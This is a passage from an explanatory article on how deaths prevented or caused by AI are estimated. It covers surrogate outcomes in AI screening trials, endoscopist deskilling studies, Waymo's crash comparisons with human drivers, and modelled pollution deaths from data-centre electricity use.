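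According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Estimates of lives saved therefore come from models. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an American model that projected 2,089 fewer deaths nationally, assuming that the increase in detection would last through repeated screening and prevent cancers. A European model found only small and uncertain reductions in cancer.

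The best support for a surrogate is a set of earlier trials in which treatments that improved it also reduced deaths by a predictable amount. The new system should also work in a similar way to those treatments and not cause deaths by some other route. In screening, a rise in cancers found is a weak surrogate because it includes overdiagnosis. A drop in interval cancers, which are diagnosed in women between screenings, is better because these cancers became apparent without screening. A drop in advanced cancers would be better still, because stage strongly affects both treatment and survival.

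MASAI has early data on tumours larger than 20 millimetres. There were 82 with AI (44 found at screening and 38 interval cancers) and 96 without it (48 of each). The lower total with AI is encouraging, but chance could easily explain the difference.

How good a surrogate has to be depends on the decision it informs. A screening program that is short of radiologists may only need to know that AI reading isn't much worse, and MASAI's interval-cancer result is reasonable evidence of that. Advertising that AI mammography saves lives requires stronger evidence.

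### A trial large enough to count deaths

Suppose 3 in every 1,000 women in a screening trial die of breast cancer over the next ten years. The formula used earlier for chatbots gives these approximate sample sizes.

| Fall in breast-cancer deaths | Deaths needed | Women followed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 210,000 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 940,000 |
| 5% | 12,000 | 4 million |

At that death rate, a trial of MASAI's size could reliably detect only a fall in breast-cancer deaths of about 27 percent or more. Mammography screening itself reduced those deaths by about 20 percent in older trials, so a better way of reading the images is unlikely to achieve 27 percent. Counting deaths from all causes would require a far larger trial, because chance variation in other deaths could hide the effect. If 50 in 1,000 women die of any cause within ten years, detecting a 10 percent fall in breast-cancer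 deaths this way would take about 17 million women.

Long follow-up is also difficult because the difference between the groups shrinks if the comparison group starts to get AI at its next screening. To prevent this, researchers would have to keep the two groups on different methods for several rounds, which becomes hard to justify once the people running the program believe AI is better. Pooling similar trials from several countries may be more realistic.

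Primary care has the same difficulty because deaths there are rare. Only 6 of the 9,691 patients in the Kenyan trial died. At that rate, a trial would need about 105,000 patients to detect even a halving of deaths. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that studying rare outcomes would require more than 100,000. For bowel cancer, according to the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, large studies such as ACCEPT, a trial of AI in colonoscopy, will be needed to learn whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

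### Missed disease and unnecessary treatment

AI can also cause deaths by making doctors miss disease, for example if a low risk score reassures the only radiologist who reads a mammogram. MASAI's interval cancers include such cases, so the overall comparison already counts them. But some patients could do worse with AI even if the average result is good. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and screening found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. The difference may be due to chance but is worth checking in other trials.

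In the British X-ray trial, the AI classified the X-rays of 55 of the 558 lung-cancer patients as normal, while the radiology reports described 86 as normal. But the AI missed 22 cancers that the reports had flagged, so replacing the radiologists with AI would have lost some diagnoses while gaining others. The AI also classified many more healthy people's X-rays as abnormal than the reports did. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 of them.

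False alarms can lead to biopsies and operations, which occasionally kill. In the invented example with 120 extra cancers, if AI also sent 2,000 healthy people for a biopsy that kills one in 2,000, the net benefit would drop from six deaths prevented to five. If it sent 12,000, there would be no net benefit.

In colonoscopy, AI leads doctors to remove more growths that are not precancerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39 percent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Removing a growth carries a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel, so a trial that reports only the number of adenomas (precancerous growths) found leaves out part of the harm.

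### Whether doctors lose their skill

AI could also cause harm less directly, if doctors who rely on it get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared roughly three months before AI was introduced with three months after.

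| Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After, with AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After, with AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Even with AI, detection was 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived, though comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI raises detection by 2.9 points. If AI makes doctors worse when it is off, a trial that alternates days with and without it will exaggerate its benefit.

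But the third row is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the fall. Detection was lower even when the AI was on, though that drop was not statistically significant, so something else may have affected all the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but those adjustments can't correct for doctors' fatigue.

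The fall may also have had little effect on cancer deaths. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this need not be harmful. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Another letter warned that trainees might learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

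A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of patients before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent after. Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from the first period to the last.

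For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval rules out a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate. Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might try less hard when they expect the AI to return, then recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian study also lasted much longer, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

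Doctors' loss of skill, even if real, harms patients only when the AI is off or makes a mistake that the doctor would once have caught. Suppose doctors find 80 percent of cancers before AI arrives and 88 percent with it, but only 74 percent when it is off. If the AI works 95 percent of the time, they find 87.3 percent overall. The AI would have to be off for more than 57 percent of examinations to leave patients worse off on average, though those examined during an outage would be worse off however rare outages were.

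## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Deaths are rare per mile driven, so studies of driverless cars mostly count crashes and injuries. Exposure is easier to measure in these studies than in studies of chatbots, because it can be counted in miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

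Waymo publishes rates and differences, from which the counts can be calculated. It reports 94.82 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than expected with human drivers, a difference of 55. The expected number for human drivers is therefore 55/0.9482, or 58, and Waymo's cars had 3.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
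| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The published rates for serious crashes, 0.01 and 0.21 per million miles, fit these counts. But 0.01 is rounded so heavily that it could mean two, three or four crashes.

### Three serious crashes

A count of 3 is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8. That range is 85 to 99 percent below the expected 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the expected number should have been only half as high, at 29, the reduction would still be 90 percent.

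The exact percentage is less meaningful. Waymo (2026) reported a 92 percent reduction in March, after 170 million miles, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* gives 94 percent after 220 million. Given the benchmark rate, these figures and the 95 percent all imply about three serious crashes. The rise from 92 to 95 percent seems to have come from further driving without another serious crash, and doesn't show that the cars improved. One more crash would lower the 95 percent to 93, and three more would lower it to 90.

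Recent crashes may also be missing. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. A late police report on a case like this could change the published figure.

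Two of the three crashes killed someone, according to an opinion article in City Journal. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour ran into a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light and killed a person in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another vehicle ran him over less than a second later and drove off.

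The San Francisco death would almost certainly have happened without the Waymo, so it isn't attributable to AI. It still belongs in the comparison, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which a stationary car was hit. Excluding blameless crashes from Waymo's figures alone would exaggerate its advantage.

### Making the crashes comparable

Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States have to report far more minor collisions than ordinary drivers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, examined 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles on public roads in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the vehicles look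 more than four times as crash-prone as they are. Waymo largely avoids this problem in its main comparison by counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

The federal road-safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the correction raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction from 74 to 82 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If police records miss some of those too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

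The crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers also both leave out vehicles that made no contact. Police records don't count these vehicles, so Waymo omits crashes in which its own car was one of them. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, that crash would not count against it. The same is true of a human who stops suddenly, so the omission biases the comparison only if driverless cars cause such crashes at a different rate than people do.

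Waymo excludes freeways from both its own mileage and the human figures. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them only in the human figures would have made human drivers look safer. Because of the exclusion, the 95 and 82 percent figures don't measure how Waymo's cars perform on freeways.

Crash rates also vary within a city. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 20 percent of their miles downtown, so their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company drives 70 percent of its miles downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 1.2 is 57 percent below the actual human average and 75 percent below the adjusted one. The second comparison is fairer because both rates are for the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

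Waymo (2025) introduced this kind of weighting in January 2025. In the same update, it began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which can only have raised Waymo's own crash total. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, the human benchmark is too low.

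The last adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes when calculating the human rate. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with another car also has a rate of 1 per 100 miles. It performed as well as the two human drivers, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with their crash rate of 0.5.

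Waymo counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. To estimate how many crashes driverless cars would prevent, anyone who multiplies Waymo's result by all the miles Americans drive has to convert crashed vehicles back to crashes. Otherwise a crash between two cars counts twice.

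### Who hits whom

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies. The driverless vehicles hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Among human drivers, the two are equally common.

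If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind about 79 times, and a Waymo hit someone else about 9 times. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. So Waymo's cars seem to avoid about 90% of the rear-end crashes that human drivers would cause, but get hit from behind about as often. Without the correction for unreported crashes, we would expect human drivers to be hit from behind about 58 times, and Waymo's 79 would look somewhat high, which hard braking could explain.

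Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 recent Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, but the crash might still have been prevented if the driver in front had driven more smoothly. This is one reason to compare all crashes, whoever was to blame.

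### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it publishes no separate result for them. If 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, a round figure close to recent American averages, only about 3.3 deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles. From that number, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing very few deaths even if Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average.

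| Deaths | Chance with 3.3 expected |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| At most one | 16% |
| At most two | 37% |

There were two, so the number of deaths is no evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

The national rate of 1.2 is for deaths, while Waymo's comparison counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If the average fatal crash kills 1.1 people and involves 1.5 vehicles, the human rate is about 1.6 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the expected number for Waymo rises to 4.4. The chance of two or fewer falls to 18 percent, so a count of two is still not unusual. Observing two when 4.4 are expected is compatible with anything from about 95 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers have to 60 percent more. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, and it changes from year to year, so a proper test would need the current rate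 for the streets that Waymo uses.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If 3 deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is 5 percent, so the cars have to travel, without a death, the distance in which human drivers would cause 3. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, made the same calculation with a rate of 1 death per 100 million miles and got 300 million miles. He estimated that Waymo, which was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, would need about 20 years to drive that far. In the first half of 2026 it drove about 100 million miles.

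Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles, but two people have died, and each death raises the requirement. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars need 250 million miles if nobody dies, 395 million after one death and 525 million after two. Waymo would therefore have to drive about another 250 million miles without a third death. Another fatal crash has since occurred in Dallas, outside the areas in Waymo's comparison. In August 2026 a vehicle there hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

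A large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If Waymo's cars really had 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 600 million miles of driving would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual confidence level. If they had 50 percent fewer, it would take about 2 billion miles to have the same chance.

For now, the case that Waymo prevents deaths depends on using serious crashes as a surrogate for deaths. They are a fairly good surrogate because most things that make a crash less likely to injure someone badly also make it less likely to kill. The biggest reductions are in crashes that often kill, such as those with pedestrians and those at intersections. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced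 the other driver. But these results depend on the company's own model of how people and cars behave.

Even if the surrogate is perfect, Waymo can't have prevented more deaths than human drivers would have caused over the same miles, which is probably about three to five. Koopman called Waymo's early statements that it was already saving lives "hype". The 55 serious crashes avoided are much better evidence than Waymo had when he wrote, but they don't show that it has saved dozens of people.

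### A check by outside researchers

Waymo's own staff wrote much of the research behind its comparison. The company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, but an outside team might make different choices, as IIHS did in July 2026. Using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, its researchers removed the driverless crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported, instead of raising the human figures to allow for unreported crashes.

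The remaining data included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. With 64 crashes against the 203 expected at the human rate, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60 and 76 percent. Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to the 82 percent the company itself reports, although the methods and years differ.

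Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, compared with the human rate, varied by city. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven little there.

The 68 percent reduction also depends on judgments about which crashes people would report. Jang used a language model to make similar judgments and classed 26.8 percent of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 percent. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, to 79 crashes, the reduction would be 61 percent. IIHS's result is therefore good evidence of a large reduction, but not of an exact figure. It also isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports.

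IIHS was more critical of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Its researchers had to delete hundreds of duplicate records and then remove about a quarter of the crashes, including some that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

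Jang found that companies record driverless cars differently. Waymo lists no operator, but Cruise listed a remote one, so a researcher who selects crashes with no operator from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and only one from another company. Jang also found that counting every towed car as a severe crash makes self-driving vehicles look worse than they are, because companies collect a car that can't resume driving by itself even if the damage is slight. A truck towed only the self-driving vehicle in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159.

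### Which human driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars. Waymo's comparison therefore estimates how its cars change current road safety, but not whether they are safer than a careful person driving a new car.

Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. If, to use invented figures, impaired drivers had 40 percent of serious crashes but drove only 5 percent of the miles, everyone else's crash rate would be 63 percent of the average. The expected number of serious crashes over Waymo's miles would then fall from 58 to 37, and Waymo's 3 would be a reduction of 92 percent instead of 95.

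Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models with modern safety features, so the newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the difference. But Waymo had only two such claims, so the true reduction relative to recent models could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 99 percent.

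In July 2026 a research program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that robotaxis in New York would mostly replace taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, and so should be compared with the professionals who drive them. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but one and a half times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

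The second claim compared three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. The confidence intervals overlapped widely: 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire vehicles. In one of the three Waymo crashes, a speeding Tesla set off a collision that involved a stationary Waymo.

A bigger problem was the definition of a serious injury. City Journal pointed out that the city's for-hire data include only critical injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. Of the 16 for-hire crashes, 15 were fatal, while across all vehicles in New York there were about 13 serious or fatal crashes for every fatal one. If that ratio also holds for taxis and Ubers, they had about 190 serious or fatal crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate was about an eighth of theirs.

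The researchers withdrew the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). In their corrected version, Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer serious or fatal ones than the for-hire vehicles, according to Nessen's *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (2026). The corrected version still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, so it can't establish what would happen if Waymo operated there.

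Despite the error, professional drivers can still be the right comparison. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still asks regulators to require that comparison before they license robotaxis. If a robotaxi takes a passenger who would have called an Uber, it should be compared with the Uber driver. If it takes someone home from a bar who would otherwise have driven drunk, it should be compared with a drunk driver, and the average human driver is too safe a benchmark.

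### Trips that replace no human driving

The estimate that Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes relies on the assumption that people would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million of its miles. But some passengers would have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that Waymo gave no proof that it was getting people out of their own cars.

If each human mile were replaced by more than one driverless mile, the extra driving would cancel part of the safety gain. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes, a driverless mile carries 18 percent of the injury risk of a human mile, so the gain would disappear only at 1/0.18, or about 5.6, driverless miles for each human mile replaced. Waymo says on its page that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 percent. This understates the increase needed, because it would be right only if the extra miles were as dangerous as human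 driving.

Waymo trips that replace no human driving add risk, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the overall effect depends on the share of Waymo's miles that replaced human driving.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replaced human driving | Injury crashes those people would have had | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,024 | 183 | 841 fewer |
| 50% | 512 | 183 | 329 fewer |
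| 18% | 184 | 183 | About the same |
| 10% | 102 | 183 | 81 more |

It seems likely that at least one in five Waymo miles replaced human driving, so Waymo has probably reduced injuries overall. But halving the share of miles that replaced human driving cuts the number of crashes prevented by more than half, so "841 fewer" is closer to a maximum than a best estimate.

Empty driving reduces the safety benefit of driverless cars. Open Plans calculates that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for Ubers and Lyfts in New York. If someone takes a Waymo instead of driving alone, each mile of the trip requires 1.71 miles of driving, at 18 percent of a human driver's risk per mile. The risk per mile of travel then falls by 69 percent instead of 82. If the Waymo replaces an Uber that drives as many empty miles as those in New York, the risk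 falls by 79 percent.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate per mile, since they carry nobody to injure. In Jang's data, the driverless vehicle was empty in about half of its crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those with a driverless vehicle injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. Empty vehicles explain about two-fifths of that gap. But they can't explain Waymo's whole advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it also had 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

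### When a person is supervising

Many cars on sale can steer and brake by themselves while a human driver watches the road. Figures for these driver-assistance systems aren't directly comparable with Waymo's, because they also depend on the driver, who is supposed to correct the system's mistakes. If a system made 10 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver caught 95 percent of them, there would be 0.5 crashes per million miles. If the driver came to trust the system and caught only 80 percent, there would be 2, even though the software hadn't changed. IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg also had a driver who was supposed to catch its errors.

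A driver-assistance system can also seem to prevent crashes simply because people use it on safer roads. Suppose cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 3 on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If 90 percent of assisted miles are on freeways, compared with 40 percent of other miles, the assisted rate is 0.75 and the unassisted rate is 2.0. A company could truthfully report over 60 percent fewer crashes per mile with the system on, even though it prevents none.

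Drivers also tend to switch the system off when the road gets difficult, which moves some of the most dangerous miles into the unassisted group. If a driver grabs the wheel a second before an impact, the analyst has to decide which group the crash belongs to.

Published claims about Tesla's safety conflict. An opinion column in Streetsblog NYC (2026) notes that Bloomberg Intelligence called Tesla ten times safer than Waymo, while other reporting found that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin performed four times worse than human drivers. Tesla sells driver assistance and has also started a robotaxi service, so the two claims may be about different products. Nobody can check either claim properly without mileage figures broken down by road type and by whether a person was supervising.

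A better test would compare all crashes of cars that have the system, whether or not it was on at the time, to all crashes of the same model without it. That would include crashes in which a driver took over too late and any harm from drivers paying less attention. Buyers who choose the system may still differ from those who don't, but if a company adds it to existing cars on a known date, researchers can compare the same owners before and after.

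## Modelling deaths that no one can trace to a case

Investigators can reconstruct a driverless-car crash, but they can't trace a heart attack to air pollution, because one caused by pollution looks like any other. They also can't trace a suicide to a chatbot that slightly raised the risk among all its users. Researchers have to calculate these effects from how many people are exposed, how much the exposure changes their risk, and how many would die without it.

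### The population attributable fraction

The *population attributable fraction* is the share of all deaths from some cause that would not have occurred without the exposure. If a proportion *p* of the population is exposed and the risk ratio is RR, the fraction is:

*p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

Suppose 10,000 people a year would die of the cause without the exposure. If 30 percent of the population is exposed and the risk ratio is 1.05, 3,150 exposed people die instead of 3,000. The extra 150 deaths are about 1.5 percent of the new total of 10,150.

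Applying that fraction to the 48,824 American suicides in 2024 gives about 720 deaths. A change of that size is too small to show up in the national total, so the total can't be used to test the estimate.

The formula assumes that the risk ratio is causal. If the exposure raises the risk by only 2 percent and confounding accounts for the other 3 points, the estimate drops from 720 deaths to about 290. If confounding accounts for all 5 points, it drops to zero.

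A correct risk ratio isn't always enough either. Suppose the exposed people already had twice the base rate of everyone else. They would have 6,300 deaths instead of the 6,000 expected without the exposure, while the others had 7,000, so the exposure would account for 300 of 13,300 deaths, or 2.3 percent. When base rates differ like this, the analyst should multiply the exposed share of the dead (47 percent) by (RR − 1)/RR, the probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's death.

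### From a data centre to a death certificate

The best-known estimate of untraceable deaths from AI comes from *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which projected that American data centres would cause 1,300 deaths in 2030. UC Riverside (2024) described this figure as the midpoint of a range from 940 to 1,590.

The researchers began with a forecast of how much electricity data centres would use and estimated what the power plants supplying it would emit. They added emissions from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. The main concern is PM2.5, particles small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Power plants emit some of these particles directly, and others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The researchers then used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model, to estimate how the pollution would spread and how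 much it would raise concentrations in each county.

The last step uses a *concentration-response function*, which relates a rise in pollution to a rise in the death rate. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, gives a common form of the calculation, where Δ is the rise in PM2.5 and β comes from studies that followed large groups of people for years:

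deaths = population × death rate × (1 − 1/e^(βΔ))

Here e^(βΔ) is the risk ratio. Everyone breathes the air, so the part in brackets is the population attributable fraction with *p* equal to 1.

According to the blogger Andy Masley, long-term exposure to an extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre raises deaths by 5 to 8 percent. At 6 percent, β is about 0.0058. If data centres raised the average American's exposure by 0.03 micrograms per cubic metre, the risk ratio would be 1.00017. About 3 million Americans die each year, so that increase would mean roughly 520 more deaths a year.

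Even so small a rise could plausibly cause deaths, because it adds to pollution that people already breathe, and researchers have found no safe threshold. Its effect depends on how steeply risk rises at current levels. The value of β is more open to doubt, because it comes from comparing people in more and less polluted places, who may also differ in income, smoking and medical care.

### Revisions and criticism

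Han and colleagues later replaced the 2030 projection with two for 2028. Their model gives 705 deaths (range 529 to 880) if data centres use 325 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, and 1,262 (947 to 1,576) if they use 580. The familiar figure of 1,300 now corresponds to the high-growth case. Neither range includes uncertainty about growth in electricity use, which affects the estimate more than the uncertainties the ranges do include.

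For 2023 they estimate 433 deaths (320 to 546) and a health cost of $6.7 billion ($5.0 to $8.3 billion). An earlier Financial Times report on the research, quoted by Mytton in *Overestimating data center public health costs*, gave $1.5 billion for what seems to be the same cost. Changes between versions can evidently shift the estimate by more than the published range covers.

The researchers assumed that backup generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. Mytton misreads this as an assumption that the generators run for 10 percent of the year, or 36 days, so he also objects that the researchers overestimated generator use about thirtyfold. The dispute hardly affects the total, because the generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths. His more important complaint was that the first version adopted a consultancy's medium-growth scenario without justifying it, which the two scenarios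 for 2028 partly address.

Some press accounts introduced errors. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* described the 1,300 as deaths from asthma, but the model covers deaths from many causes, and according to Masley about half of all deaths from PM2.5 are cardiovascular. He also argues that readers easily mistake the projection for a large national problem, when outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year. By that comparison, data centres caused about 0.5 percent of the deaths in 2023. That share is too small to call them a leading source of pollution deaths, but the comparison doesn't lower the estimate of 433 deaths.

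### Which power plant works harder

To estimate what data centres add, researchers have to decide which power plants' output to attribute to them. Suppose nuclear and coal plants each supply half of a region's power, and the nuclear plants are already running at full capacity. When a data centre opens, coal plants supply all of the extra electricity. The *average* method assigns the data centre half nuclear and half coal power, while the *marginal* method assigns it only coal.

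Han and colleagues used the average method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, modelled which generators respond to the demand. They estimated 650 deaths in 2023, with 513 from PM2.5 (confidence interval 469 to 557) and 137 from ozone (90 to 183). Some Midwestern states had among the highest death rates, although much of the demand was in Virginia and Texas, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*.

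Edwards (2026) reports in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* that data centres accounted for 3.8 percent of electricity generation in this study but 5.3 percent of the deaths that generation caused. If the researchers had assigned data centres an average share of the deaths, the total would have been 650 × 3.8/5.3, or 466. That is close to the 433 from the average method, so the choice of method probably explains most of the gap between the two estimates.

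Muller also used the average method for 2025. He reports damage in dollars, but dividing his $4.6 billion estimate of the damage from local air pollution by the $10 million he assigns to each death gives about 460 deaths.

| | Year | Electricity counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Average mix, plus backup generators | 433 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Generators that respond to demand | 650 |
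| Muller | 2025 | Average mix | About 460 |

The true number could be outside this range, even though the totals are similar. When Muller used a steeper concentration-response function, his estimate of total damage rose by $6.1 billion, which implies more than 1,000 deaths instead of 460.

The marginal method better estimates what would have happened without data centres, at least in the short run. Over several years, demand also affects which power plants are built or kept open. Han and colleagues note that Virginia's main utility plans to keep over 2,000 megawatts of coal capacity until 2039 and build almost 6,000 megawatts of gas plants, partly to supply data centres. A model of one year's generation could miss these effects. It could also miss benefits if data centres pay for new clean power that other customers later use.

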